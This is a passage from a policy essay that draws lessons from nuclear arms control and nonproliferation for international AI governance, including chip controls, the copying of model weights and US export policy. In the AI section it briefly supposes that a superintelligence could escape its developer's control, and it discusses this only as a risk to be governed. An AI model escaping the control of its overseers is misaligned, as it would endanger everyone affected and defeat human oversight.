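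New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the remaining checks. President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep the numerical limits for another year, but Trump turned this down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said Russia was violating it. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer suited a world with several (RFE/RL).

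No limits have replaced it. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, because its own arsenal is a fraction of theirs. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, which may mean that China's position is changing or may simply be an omission. China's refusal resembles the Soviet Union's in 1964, when a freeze would have locked in American superiority. The Soviet Union negotiated once it had caught up, so China may become more willing as its arsenal grows, but the United States and Russia would then have to accept it as an equal.

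Technology weakened SALT I, a shift in power made the ABM Treaty easier to leave, and broken obligations and China's growing strength weakened the INF Treaty and New START. Domestic politics mattered throughout, since a different American president might well have kept the ABM Treaty or accepted Putin's offer. In these cases, neither side used a secret violation to gain a decisive military lead, the outcome that makes governments most afraid to restrain themselves.

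### What equals left unlimited

Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited things the rivals could count, such as silos, submarines, interceptors, one class of missile and, with inspectors' help, deployed warheads. They also limited where some weapons could go. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits these treaties with much of the steep fall in American and Russian stockpiles since the Cold War. The end of the Soviet threat must also have made cuts easier.

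The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly did not limit what they could not observe. No treaty in force between them capped warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, and none stopped either side from making its missiles more accurate. The SALT agreements expressly allowed each side to modernise the weapons it kept. This is roughly what the theory of repeated games predicts, since a limit holds only if each side can notice the other's breach in time.

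The ABM Treaty went furthest towards restricting technology itself, because it banned the development and testing of interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. American negotiators had understood the ban to begin at field testing, which would have been visible, unlike laboratory research. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed testing of newer kinds of defence, but Congress resisted and the administration never carried out such tests.

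The INF Treaty was the only treaty that made the United States and the Soviet Union destroy a whole class of nuclear missile they had already deployed. Each gave up less than this suggests, because it could still hit the same targets with missiles launched from submarines or from its own territory.

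## Does restraint last when the enforcer weakens or makes exceptions?

The American-Soviet arms treaties ended when one side no longer wanted them, while the NPT, which is older than any of them, still has 191 members. The NPT's survival fits Keohane's claim that rules can outlast the power behind them, but membership alone is weak evidence. If American enforcement was a major reason for restraint, then as it becomes weaker or less even, we would expect more governments to seek nuclear weapons, or the means to make fuel for them, and fewer to accept inspection.

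### Exceptions for friends

The United States never enforced restraint evenly. Besides reaching the 1969 understanding with Israel, it settled in 1977 for South Africa's promise not to test a bomb. Pakistan got the most generous terms. In 1981, with Soviet troops in Afghanistan, the Reagan administration offered it $3.2 billion in aid over six years, and Congress waived the sanctions. American officials told General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, not to test a weapon or pass on the technology.

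Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (2015), argue that Washington tried to stop the Israeli, South African and Pakistani programmes, failed, and then bargained for whatever limits it could still get, rather than simply excusing the three states. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, count the deals that kept the three arsenals out of sight among the successes of American policy. That seems fair for Israel, which has never announced its weapons, and for South Africa, which later dismantled its own. The claim is harder to defend for Pakistan. Washington cut off most aid in 1990, once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and Pakistan tested in 1998. Meanwhile its leading enrichment scientist, A. Q. Khan, sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The exception for Pakistan probably did more damage through these sales than through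 the example it set.

India's exception is a better test of whether other states follow, because it was public. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that export nuclear technology, had refused to supply reactors or fuel to any country outside the NPT unless it placed all its nuclear sites under safeguards. President George W. Bush wanted India as a partner against a rising China and as a customer for American reactors. In 2008 he persuaded the group to waive the rule for India. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons.

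When the Nuclear Suppliers Group let India buy reactors in 2008 while keeping its nuclear weapons, critics warned that NPT members would wonder why they had given up the bomb. No member has left the treaty since. The precedent had more effect on suppliers, as China went on to sell Pakistan more reactors without asking the group for a waiver.

### Saudi Arabia's enrichment clause

The latest exception is a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed on 22 July 2026. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, the agreement could lead to uranium enrichment in the kingdom if a two-year joint study finds that this makes commercial sense. Under most such agreements, the partner is expected to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. Saudi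 Arabia instead accepted a bilateral arrangement that covers only installations built under the agreement.

The day after the signing, President Trump made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel. He also insisted there would be no enrichment on Saudi soil, although the text allows for an American-built enrichment plant there, as the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026) points out. The version he sent to Congress contains neither condition. AGSI expects the deal to come into force in December 2026, though the Democrats who take over Congress in January could obstruct it.

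Washington has less power to insist on strict terms in nuclear deals than it had in the 1970s. In 1975 the main alternative suppliers to South Korea were American allies, and they eventually cooperated. Of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, American firms supplied four, and Chinese and Russian firms supplied nineteen. The law firm Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* predicts that if the agreement collapses, Saudi Arabia will probably turn to China or another supplier with fewer conditions. According to Anderson and colleagues, the United States wanted a binding promise from Vietnam in 2014 not to enrich uranium, but accepted a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia would sell reactors on easier terms.

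Other governments have noticed the Saudi terms. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its own nuclear agreement with Washington, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Emirates may ask for a revision if a neighbour gets a better deal.

### South Korea asks for the same

South Korea still needs American consent to enrich uranium, under an agreement dating from 1974. After the Saudi signing, The Korea Times asked in an editorial why a treaty ally that accepted the Additional Protocol in 2004 should have fewer rights than a country that has not. It called for South Korea to have the same standing as Japan, which can enrich without asking case by case.

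In November 2025 the United States and South Korea published a joint fact sheet that combined $350 billion of South Korean investment and tariff concessions with American support for nuclear-powered submarines and a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The promises do not legally depend on one another, but Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that South Korea's presidential security office blames investment delays for holding up the security talks, which have effectively stalled since a first meeting in early June. Fifty years ago the United States withheld nuclear cooperation to keep South Korea from reprocessing, but permission to reprocess now seems to have become part of a trade bargain.

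A civilian enrichment plant under safeguards is legal and is not a weapons programme, but it would bring South Korea closer to a bomb. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, found that a record 76% of South Koreans favoured a national nuclear arsenal. One reason is that North Korean missiles can now reach American cities, which revives de Gaulle's doubt about American protection. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might have to build its own weapons if the threat grew. That April the Washington Declaration gave Seoul a larger say in nuclear planning and more visits by American forces, and South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues read this as the United States having to "pay more" for the same restraint.

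The people who would make the decision are more cautious. A 2024 CSIS survey of South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders found that just over half opposed a national bomb and about a third supported it. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in 2025, has called the idea irresponsible. In June 2026 Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). South Korea imports all the fuel for its 26 commercial reactors, and under Miller's theory this kind of dependence should deter it from building a bomb.

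Governments elsewhere have also begun to doubt American protection. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look at its nuclear options, and Poland's president asked Washington to station American warheads there. Polish leaders were mostly asking for a stronger guarantee, backed by an ally's nuclear weapons. Japan's long-standing policy is not to own or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, and Steptoe finds the public debate about that policy more ambiguous than before.

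### What the war did to inspections in Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Three years later President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Iran then expanded its enrichment far beyond the limits. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

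The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and it interrupted the inspections. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the attack began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

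Inspections partly recovered before a second war cut them back again. In November 2025, the director general told the IAEA's board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting. Iran has not told inspectors what became of its highly enriched uranium.

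A weak enforcer could not have attacked Iran's nuclear sites as these attacks did, but they left the rest of the world knowing less about Iran's nuclear material. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that blaming his country reverses cause and effect. His government has an interest in that argument, and Western governments accuse it of having obstructed the agency for over two decades. But other states can see that bombs fell on safeguarded sites in a country that belonged to the NPT, while North Korea, which left the treaty and tested weapons, has not been attacked.

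Some Iranian politicians have drawn that lesson. In March the spokesman of parliament's national security commission wrote that the treaty had brought Iran no benefit, though he denied that Iran intended to build a bomb (The Express Tribune, *Iran weighing possible withdrawal from Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Soon afterwards a member of parliament introduced a bill to leave the treaty, and members were still debating withdrawal in November. An analyst in Tehran told the German broadcaster DW that Iranians have often discussed leaving but that it has never become government policy.

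### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. On 22 May 2026 they ended four weeks of talks in New York without an agreed text, for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that he had not put the final draft forward because he knew there was no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that the hardest dispute was over a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

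Like Iran, the five recognised nuclear powers were an obstacle. Despite their quarrels, they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives their resistance as a second reason for the failure. Russian objections also seem to have led to the removal of a paragraph on North Korea's weapons.

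It is unclear how much the failure to agree on a final text in 2026 matters. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on one in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty survived. The 2015 conference broke down over American objections about the Middle East, and the 2022 one over Russian objections about Ukraine. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the legal obligations remain, and members have scheduled another conference for 2031 (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Still, the United States could not get one sentence about Iran adopted in 2026, whereas in 1995 it and its partners won agreement to extend the treaty indefinitely.

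### Weaker threats or emptier promises

Anderson and colleagues argue that American success rested on material power, on agreement at home that made American promises last from one president to the next, and on other states' belief that American leadership was legitimate. They think all three are declining. By one index of the resources a country needs to fight a conventional war, the American share of world power fell from 15% in 1989 to 13% in 2016, while China's rose from 11% to 23%. A stronger China also gives targets of American pressure an alternative partner. By 2022 Iran was selling China more oil under American sanctions than it had sold in 2017 without them.

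Writing for CNAS in 2019, Miller put more weight on the promise that should accompany a threat, because a government has little reason to stop if the United States will punish it anyway. He added Libya and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal to the broken deals with Iraq and North Korea. NATO helped to overthrow Libya's Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes.

A simple example with invented numbers combines the two arguments. Suppose sanctions cost a state *S*, its weapons programme is worth *V* to it, and the sanctions have a chance *q* of staying even if it stops. Stopping saves the state (1 − *q*)*S* on average, so it stops if that is more than *V*. With *S* at 40, *V* at 25 and *q* at 0.2, stopping saves 32 and the state stops. If a new trading partner cuts the cost of sanctions to 30, stopping saves 24 and the state carries on. It also carries on if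 *S* stays at 40 but *q* rises to 0.5, because stopping then saves 20. If *q* is 1, stopping saves nothing, so no sanction is large enough to make the state stop.

Miller's account explains the Iran case in 2018 better than declining power does, since the United States had enough power to reimpose sanctions over its allies' objections and used it to break its own promise. Declining power better explains the terms Washington accepted from Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The difference matters because a government can restore trust in its promises faster than it can regain its share of the reactor market. Miller suggested giving Congress a formal vote on nuclear deals, providing sanctions relief promptly, and putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. Trump's demand that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel conflicts with the last suggestion, as does linking South Korean fuel to South Korean investment.

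### Has anyone started a programme?

As far as outsiders know, no government has begun a new nuclear weapons programme since the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. South Korea and Saudi Arabia have asked Washington for permission to make nuclear fuel, which suggests that American consent still matters to them. Iran is the main uncertainty, because it has material for a weapon that inspectors cannot see. So far the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived American exceptions and relative decline, as Keohane would expect, but inspection has largely collapsed in Iran, where it mattered most.

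A few years without a new programme would prove little, because new programmes have been rare since the late 1970s. If programmes start independently of one another, the chance of seeing none start in *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of years between starts.

| Average gap between new programmes | No starts in 5 years | No starts in 10 years | No starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
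| 15 years (the recent rate) | 72% | 51% | 26% |
| 7.5 years (twice the recent rate) | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 2 years (the old rate) | 8% | Under 1% | Close to 0% |

Eight years without a known new nuclear weapons programme is good evidence that programmes are not starting as often as they did in the 1960s. But a gap that long would be unsurprising even if the chance of a new programme each year had doubled, and it would take about 22 years without one to make a doubling unlikely. A programme could also have started in secret, since Iraq's stayed hidden for a decade.

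Decisions to start nuclear weapons programs aren't really independent either. Saudi Arabia ties its nuclear plans to Iran's, as CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* notes, and its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. Restraint could therefore hold for many years and then fail in several countries at once. A fair test of Keohane's claim would have to run into the 2040s and would also need the United States to stop enforcing, which it has not done.

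## Do the nuclear lessons carry over to AI?

Threats, inspections and arms treaties worked best under particular conditions. How much we can learn about AI from the nuclear record depends on how far AI shares those conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a protector or supplier | South Korea and Taiwan needed American protection and reactors | America's allies need its protection, but China does not, and the United States needs foreign chips |
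| A scarce input that outsiders can watch | Enriched uranium and plutonium | The most advanced chips, for now |
| A clear line between peaceful and dangerous use | Disputed, but based on stable physical quantities | Disputed, and the quantities change as algorithms improve |
| Long lead times | Years for the plants and the weapon | Years for a chip factory, months for a model |
| State control of the work | Governments ran or commissioned it | Private firms lead |
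| An acceptable substitute | An ally's protection, or other weapons | Perhaps existing AI models and nuclear deterrence |

### How scholars use the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that much of the analogy's value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Writers borrowed concepts such as deterrence and took warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Equally ambitious ideas for AI are also easier to discuss because governments once seriously debated that plan.

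The review is better evidence of how people use the nuclear analogy than of whether the lessons they draw are right. Hatz left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or made no recommendations about AI, so most of the writers included had already found the comparison worthwhile. Even so, most of those who considered an IAEA for AI stressed that software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

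In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear comparison misleads policymakers. They say AI has uses across the whole economy and no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They add that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a state's position. They would rather build on bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

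Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea unproven. Their point about gradual value therefore fits today's models better than the systems that proposed treaties would ban. Their point about inputs is a more serious objection, because most plans for AI restraint rely on controlling chips.

### The chip supply chain

The American company Nvidia dominates AI chip design, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made by a few firms, including SK Hynix in South Korea. Japanese firms supply essential equipment and materials. New factories in the United States will still rely on TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, according to Radar Digital's *AI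 chips in the US*.

Inspectors tracking new chips would therefore have few factories to watch. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges this considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. He estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so controls on training can tolerate the smuggling of a few hundred. Nuclear controls can tolerate less leakage, because eight kilograms of stolen plutonium could give a state a bomb.

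Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have already moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and that a few firms' dominance of the supply chain is temporary. Export controls also give the excluded country a reason to develop its own technology. The evidence from China is mixed. @lithos_graphein (2026) reports in *Lithography War*, a specialist blog, that Chinese factories still make advanced chips with the Western tools they could buy, while Chinese toolmakers work on replacements for the restricted ones. But Sirois (2026), in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*, reports that ASML still has its monopoly on EUV machines, which are sold out through 2028. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of these machines had reached China. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits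 of Reverse Engineering in China*, caution that having a machine is a long way from being able to copy it.

Horowitz and Kahn also overstate the contrast with nuclear materials. Sweden could mine uranium from its own shale, while South Korea struggled to get a reprocessing plant. What was scarce was mostly industrial equipment and suppliers willing to sell it. The suppliers' advantage was temporary too, since Pakistan learned to enrich uranium and then sold enrichment equipment to others. Chips are more like enrichment plants than ore, and nuclear controls delayed proliferation even though they did not last forever.

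In AI, however, the dependence is mutual. In 1975 South Korea needed reactors and credits from the United States, which needed little from South Korea's nuclear industry. To control chips, Washington needs cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. All four rely on American protection to some extent, but each supplies something that American AI firms cannot yet replace. China, the state that Washington most wants to restrain, does not rely on American protection.

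### Weights, algorithms and firms

Chips matter most during training, which produces a file of numbers called weights. For the largest openly available models, this file is about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few. Copying a model takes only storage, while each extra bomb needs its own plutonium. An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium because some is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Nobody has a way to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone.

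Some firms publish their models' weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). A rule against spreading dangerous models would therefore have to stop them during training, or at least before release.

Better algorithms also weaken limits on training. Barnett reports estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has never fallen nearly that fast. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it above 10²². Suppose that a dangerous model needs 10²⁵ operations when the treaty takes effect. If the factor is 3, developers could train the model without breaking the ban after about two years, and without any monitoring after a little over six. If the factor is 60, they could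 do so after seven months and twenty months.

This is why the draft treaty also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would extend nonproliferation to algorithms and to the best training data, which companies would have to guard as secrets. Barnett argues that few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without rivals noticing. This obstacle would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves, which the leading companies are racing to achieve.

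Private leadership in AI makes restraint easier in some ways. Firms have to obey courts and regulators, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that even governments that lag in technology can fine Google billions of dollars. A company cannot leave its country's laws on three months' notice, the way a state can leave the NPT. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager doubt that governments will leave such a powerful technology to firms for long. Companies also have far more money at stake in AI than any industry had in selling atomic bombs, and Barnett expects them to lobby against limits.

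Short lead times may be the worst problem for enforcement. A new chip industry takes many years to build, but rivals often replicate an AI advance within months. In 1975 American officials had time for several rounds of talks with Seoul because the French plant did not yet exist. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model may provide information, but too late to serve as a warning.

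### Who drew the nuclear line?

Critics of the analogy often say that nuclear technology has a firm line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI has none. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies that the nuclear line was itself the result of political, legal and technical negotiation. Most proliferation crises, she writes, arose because governments disagreed about where it lay. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

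Two cases suggest that nuclear technology has no natural boundary between peaceful and military use either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed South Korea's reprocessing plant, but the United States did not, and India called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. The lack of a natural boundary in AI therefore does not prove that governments cannot agree on one.

Nuclear negotiators could argue about quantities that stayed the same from one year to the next, such as the share of uranium-235 in fuel or the kilograms of plutonium in a bomb. Governments could use training compute in the same way, though they would have to keep lowering the limit. Compute would also be harder to inspect. Daley describes a training cluster as a visible industrial installation that draws a great deal of power, but the same machines may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.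 A foreign inspector might therefore learn much more about a country's armed forces from a data centre than from an enrichment plant.

### Binding the leaders

The superpowers enforced the NPT on other states while keeping their own arsenals. Enforcement took some effort, but it preserved their advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a version for AI, which they call "NPT+". A few major powers would keep the most advanced systems and agree on norms for using them, while other countries would share in the benefits, for example through online services that let people use a model without holding its weights. Leaders would find this easier to accept than a ban, because they would not have to open their laboratories to inspectors. Cheating would also matter less, since the tenth state to get the bomb changes the balance of power much less than the first.

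They think this could be enough if the danger levels off. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, extra warheads were worth little, which made limits easier to accept. But if each more powerful AI system brings more advantage and more risk, members of the club might cause the catastrophe themselves.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes denying rogue actors chips and dangerous models, much as nonproliferation denies terrorists bomb material. It expresses doubt that the great powers would all stand down together. Denying access makes sense if the main danger is misuse by terrorists or small states. It offers much less protection against a leading developer losing control of its own system, because a superintelligence would be equally dangerous wherever it escaped.

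A ban meant to prevent that would have to bind the United States and China before anyone else. American buyers take 80% of advanced chips (Zafar 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*), and Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. The country best placed to enforce a limit on training would therefore also have the most to give up, which was not true in the nuclear cases of South Korea and Taiwan.

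The American-Soviet treaties are a closer parallel. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses them as its main reference partly because they are the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could rely on. But those treaties depended on the two sides being roughly equal. Daley points out that a state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to let rivals monitor it. The superpowers also kept large arsenals, so small violations mattered little. An extra 100 secret warheads change very little when each side is allowed 1,000, but they could decide a war if both sides have promised to have none. A ban on superintelligence is like the second case, because it would allow none.

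The leaders' task is easier than nuclear disarmament in two ways. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so no government would have to destroy one. Leaders who thought their own system might escape their control would also have a reason to stop even if their rivals did not. Sweden is the better precedent here, because Erlander came to believe the bomb would make his country less safe.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that international control of AI would face some of the obstacles that have long blocked international control of atomic energy, but that joint safety research might succeed where other initiatives fail.

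### The missing substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Small states have given up nuclear weapons, but they could rely on a great power to protect them, an option great powers don't have.

They explain away the apparent exceptions. The nuclear powers lost little by banning biological weapons in 1972, since British analysts thought germs would add a negligible amount to the "megaton bomb". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The ABM Treaty limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once those defences began to look practical.

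Other cases are harder tests of the finding. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Daley recounts that the treaty left out underground tests because Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year to check for them and Washington had asked for seven. Both sides went on testing underground, which was a good substitute for the banned tests.

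Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans their use and transfer, as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early. But armies had many other ways to disable soldiers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more serious challenge. Its 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, must destroy their stocks. Inspectors can demand to visit a suspected site at 12 hours' notice, and the member may not refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). This rule and the INF Treaty's inspections at missile factories undermine the paper's broader claim that major powers have been unwilling to accept invasive monitoring. The convention does not refute the point about substitutes, because the major powers had nuclear and conventional weapons that served them better than gas.

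Battleships are probably the best counterexample. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the ships that most admirals expected to decide a war at sea, and scrapped some of their own. But they kept the rest and put more effort into cruisers, submarines and aircraft. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later. The nuclear treaties are similar. Washington and Moscow had no substitute for nuclear weapons, but they cut their numbers because the warheads they kept could do the work of the ones they gave up.

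Leading powers have therefore accepted limits on their most important weapons, but in none of these cases did they give one up completely without a substitute. This is a weaker obstacle to an AI treaty than it sounds, because very few technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable. Nuclear weapons may be the only clear case since 1850, so governments have had hardly any chances to set a precedent. The claim that no leading power has given up such a weapon without a substitute is also hard to disprove, because it is easy to find a partial substitute for almost any weapon after the fact.

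Existing AI models could replace part of what a ban would take away. Under the regime Barnett describes, people could keep running them, which would preserve much of the economic benefit. Governments would also want insurance against a rival that cheated, and nuclear weapons could provide it if the rival's secret system could not disable them. A government that expected superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent would have no such insurance and would be very hard to persuade to accept a ban.

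## Could the United States enforce AI restraint alone?

In 1975 the United States could threaten South Korea with the loss of reactor credits, and it now has similar levers over AI. It can refuse to license exports of chips and chipmaking machines, cut off the computing power foreign firms rent, bar foreigners from American models, and put its protection of an ally in doubt. These levers are strongest under US-led conditions, meaning the United States and its allies hold a clear lead in AI and control its key inputs. They could probably stop most American allies and partners from building a forbidden system. But Chinese developers remain less than a year behind, and Washington has not yet used any of the levers to limit what American companies train.

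### What each state needs from Washington

American export law covers many goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. In June 2026 the German firm Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, according to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the bureau's power over the chip industry to its dependence on American design software, which others may eventually replace.

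South Korea is again the easiest ally to press. In August 2025 the bureau stopped letting foreign-owned chip factories in China import American tools without a licence. It said it would license existing operations but not expansions or upgrades. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two South Korean memory makers, now depend on annual licences, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Seoul also relies on American troops and needs American consent to enrich uranium.

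Taiwan depends on the United States even more, but that does not make it easier to threaten. If Washington abandoned Taiwan, Beijing might gain control of the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. An American threat to abandon the island is therefore hard to believe, but Washington could credibly threaten to withhold particular chips or models.

| State | What Washington could withhold | What limits the threat |
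|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Troops, nuclear consent, yearly licences for its factories in China | American AI firms need its memory chips |
| Taiwan | Arms, and the prospect of military help | Abandoning it could hand its chip factories to Beijing |
| Japan | Treaty protection, chips and models | It supplies essential chipmaking equipment and materials |
| Netherlands | NATO protection, American technology | Nobody else makes ASML's most advanced machines |
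| United Arab Emirates | Licence-free chips, defence partnership | It has money and could look for other suppliers |
| China | Chips, rented computing power, access to models | It does not need American protection, and it can retaliate |

With the Gulf states, Washington has mostly used rewards. In July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. It cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion, and its promise to match its own AI construction with investment in American data centres. The published terms do not limit which AI models the Emirates may train. Washington could add such a limit later, because data centres need new chips every few years, but it would be asking for more than the original agreement required.

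### Four years of chip controls

The controls on China have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Biden administration requires licences for advanced chips bound for China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | The requirement extends to Chinese-headquartered firms in other countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule introduces worldwide licensing for chips and controls the weights of closed models | Tighter |
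| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will drop that rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on blacklisted companies extend to firms they at least half own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | The administration suspends the September rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case | Looser |
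| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest Washington has come to a worldwide system of AI nonproliferation. According to a summary on JD Supra, it gave easier terms to the United States and 17 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The Trump administration dropped it before it was clear whether other governments would tolerate such a ranking.

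The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the September 2025 rule after about six weeks. The suspension runs until 9 November 2026 and is part of a trade truce in which China also postponed new controls on its rare-earth exports. Those exports gave China leverage that South Korea lacked in 1975.

A month after the truce, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The resulting regulation, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the exports won't delay American orders, and buyers must screen their own customers. These conditions protect America's relative position but do not limit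 what a Chinese buyer may train.

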